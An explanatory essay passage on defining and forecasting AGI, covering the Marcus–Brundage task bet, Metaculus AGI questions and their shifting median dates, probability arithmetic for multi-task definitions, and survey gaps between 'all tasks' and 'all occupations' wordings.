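| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who may not be an expert |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

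If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The system may adapt to each task, using up to about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems don't count. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. In January 2025, its *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

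The list covers artistic tasks well. The film task also tests perception and some social understanding, since a viewer has to see what is happening and get the jokes. No task is political, although a legal brief requires persuasion, and none requires the system to deal with an upset person. Marcus's earlier lists included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but he and Brundage dropped physical tasks from the bet because progress in hardware is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. These reasons are sensible for a bet but irrelevant to whether an AGI needs a body.

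A reader who commented on the bet objected that hardly anyone can write a book that deserves a Pulitzer or make a discovery that deserves a Nobel. Forrester likewise thinks several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. A system can fail only two tasks, so even if it does the other seven perfectly, it has to succeed at one of the three prize-level tasks. Few people, if any, could do that and also write legal briefs, produce 10,000 lines of flawless code and formalise proofs. Even the obituaries have to match those in the New York Times, which is a lot to ask of an ordinary adult. Roytburg nonetheless lists an Oscar-calibre screenplay among the things a well-educated adult can write.

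Marcus and Brundage can reply that they only described what would count as strong evidence of generality, and didn't say that a system which can do six of the tasks isn't an AGI. A very hard test can still be useful, because passing it shows a lot even if failing it shows little. The objection is stronger against anyone who uses the list to argue that AGI hasn't arrived.

On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. OpenAI soon reported that Astra had formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, which makes his statement hard to believe now for the last task. But the terms require 20 successes out of 20 on papers from different areas of mathematics, so somebody has to organise the test. The judges may also have to decide whether a mathematical proof can be a Nobel-calibre discovery, and how much help from a mathematician is too much.

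### What a finite test can show

Any test contains far fewer tasks than "general" covers. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare this with a children's story in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. It has a room for carrots and a hall for tall things. The last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads Grover outdoors.

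Raji and colleagues criticise tests of vision and language that people had begun to treat as measures of general ability, such as ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. They argue that the tasks in such tests are "samples of convenience", which researchers chose because they were easy to get and not because a theory called for them. They deliberately set AGI aside, but their criticism applies even more strongly to tests of AGI, because AGI is supposed to cover a wider range than vision or language alone.

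*A Definition of AGI* partly answers them by taking its tasks from a theory of human abilities. Another possible answer is to choose tasks at random, much as pollsters learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand. If a system fails 26% of the tasks in some range, it has only about a 5% chance of passing ten drawn at random (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Passing all ten would therefore be good evidence that it fails less than about a quarter of the range. It would have to pass about 300 in a row to give equally good evidence that it fails less than 1%.

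Nobody has a list of all the tasks in the world comparable to a pollster's list of voters, so someone has to decide what range of tasks to sample from. That choice largely determines which tasks are required. A low failure rate can also hide a serious weakness. If 1% of the tasks involve comforting someone, a system could pass 99% of the tasks and be unable to comfort anyone.

### Two forecasts on Metaculus

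Forecasters also have to choose which tasks an AGI must be able to do. Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive, and each requires a single system to meet four criteria. A user named Anthony posted the one with easier criteria, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and Matthew Barnett posted the one with harder criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

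| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do the tasks | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on sentences where common sense shows what a word refers to | Average 90% on a large test of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in each |
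| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or robot | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, using a suitable robot |

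The most obvious addition in the harder question is a robot that must build a model car, but the question also includes a tougher conversation test and a programming test. The gap between the two forecasts therefore reflects more than the extra time people expect robots to take. The robot test is lenient in one way, because a single successful demonstration is enough, even after 99 failures.

Some of the criteria could exclude a system for reasons other than lack of ability. Today's models learn from so much of the internet that they have probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a model could do the mathematics perfectly and still not qualify. A model trained never to pretend to be a person might fail either Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria for weakly general AI, because it is the only one with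 an opponent trying to make the machine fail. A system could also fail to qualify because nobody holds the test, and the Loebner contest hasn't taken place for years.

The forecasts have changed a good deal. The table gives their median dates, with half of the combined forecast falling before each date and half after it.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
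| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Decoder reported an even earlier forecast for weakly general AI, January 2026, which was about 25 years sooner than people had expected in early 2020. From the end of 2024 to June 2026, the predicted date kept moving later, so it stayed about two years away. Then both forecasts moved earlier, by about nine months for weakly general AI and more than two years for general AI. Readers can't tell from the medians whether people had changed their minds about robots, conversation or AI as a whole, because each question combines several tasks into one date.

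The latest forecasts are still very uncertain. On Metaculus, the middle half of the forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

A third Metaculus question shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. Forecasters expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast for general AI. Taken at face value, the forecasts suggest that a superintelligence may arrive before an AI that can pass Barnett's four tests, which include building a model car. However, adding medians is only a rough method, and far fewer people answered the third question.

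### How longer lists lower the odds

Suppose a forecaster thinks that by the end of 2030, AI will have mastered office work with a probability of 0.9, social tasks with a probability of 0.8, and housework with a probability of 0.5. If an AGI needs only office work, she should give AGI a 90% chance. If it needs all three, and success at one has no connection with success at the others, the chance is:

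0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

The real figure could be higher or lower because failures at the three kinds of task may be connected. For example, out of 100 equally likely futures, AI might fail at office work in 10, at social tasks in 20 and at housework in 50.

- If no two failures ever happen in the same future, something goes wrong in 10 + 20 + 50 = 80 futures. AI masters everything in the other 20, so the chance is 0.2.
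- If the failures overlap as much as possible, all of them happen in the same 50 futures. AI masters everything in the other 50, so the chance is 0.5.

The true figure is probably nearer the top of this range, because one advance can help with several kinds of task. Better language models, for example, also turned out to be better at controlling robots. But if AGI has to do housework, the forecaster can't give it more than a 50% chance. Someone who agrees with her about every task, but thinks AGI only has to do office work, will give it 90%.

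Forecasts also depend heavily on whether a system must do all the tasks or just most of them. If there are ten unrelated tasks and AI has a 90% chance of mastering each, the chance that it masters all ten is about 35%. The chance that it masters at least eight, the threshold in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, is about 93%.

### All tasks and all occupations

Two descriptions of nearly the same tasks can produce very different forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Some of the researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and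 their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2116.

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for all occupations shouldn't be later than the date for all tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Different people answered the two versions, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves. Grace and colleagues didn't know what caused the gap. The people who estimated a date for all occupations had first considered several particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them how much a job involves. The word "task" may instead make people think of something short and well defined, like translating a page.

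The dates are now mainly of historical interest because AI has improved so much since 2023. Even between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for all occupations 48 years earlier. But a new survey could easily have the same problem if it used only one of the wordings.

One way to avoid the problem is to ask about the effects of AI. Halperin helped run a more recent survey of several groups, from the general public to AI researchers, and told Roytburg that most people expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. He also suggests watching inflation-adjusted interest rates, which should rise by roughly one percentage point for each point of extra growth that investors expect. Growth and interest rates have clear definitions, and using them avoids having to decide which tasks count. But they depend on how much people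 use AI and gain from it, as well as on what it can do, so a machine that could do every human task would add nothing to growth if the law kept everyone from using it.

### What a forecast question must specify

Geoffrey Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, pointed out in June 2026 that a vague goal can be clear enough while it is distant but open to dispute once it is close. Two friends who agree to meet "in Paris" know enough to book their trains, but will have trouble finding each other there. In 2005 nobody needed to settle whether an AGI had to do laundry, because every version of AGI seemed a long way off. By 2026 AI had reached some versions but not others, and people who had used the word in the same way for years found that they disagreed.

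A useful forecast question therefore needs to include:

- **The tasks.** It should list them or say what range the testers will draw them from. If the range is "valuable work", it also needs a date, since prices and jobs change.
- **The standard.** This includes which people the system must match, how often it must succeed and how many tasks it may fail.
- **The preparation.** A robot that learns a kitchen from one tour is more impressive than one that has had a thousand demonstrations there.
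- **The system.** The question should say whether several models may share the work, what software and equipment they may use, and how much they may cost to run.
- **The judges.** Someone has to run the test by a certain date, and forecasters need to know what happens if nobody does.

Here is an example question for a practical, embodied task: "By the end of 2029, will a single AI system, using a robot that costs less than $50,000, make vegetable soup without help in at least 45 of 50 homes? An independent laboratory will pick the homes at random from a list of volunteers. Neither the system nor its developers may have seen the homes before. An attempt counts if the residents are willing to eat the soup. If nobody has run the test by the end of 2029, the laboratory will judge from the best available evidence."

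People could still disagree about the answer, but they would have much less room to disagree about what the question means. Forecasters could answer a similar question for each kind of task, and readers could then use the forecasts for the tasks their own definition requires. Forecasters would also need to answer a question about whether a single system will pass all the tests, because separate probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 are consistent with a combined probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5.
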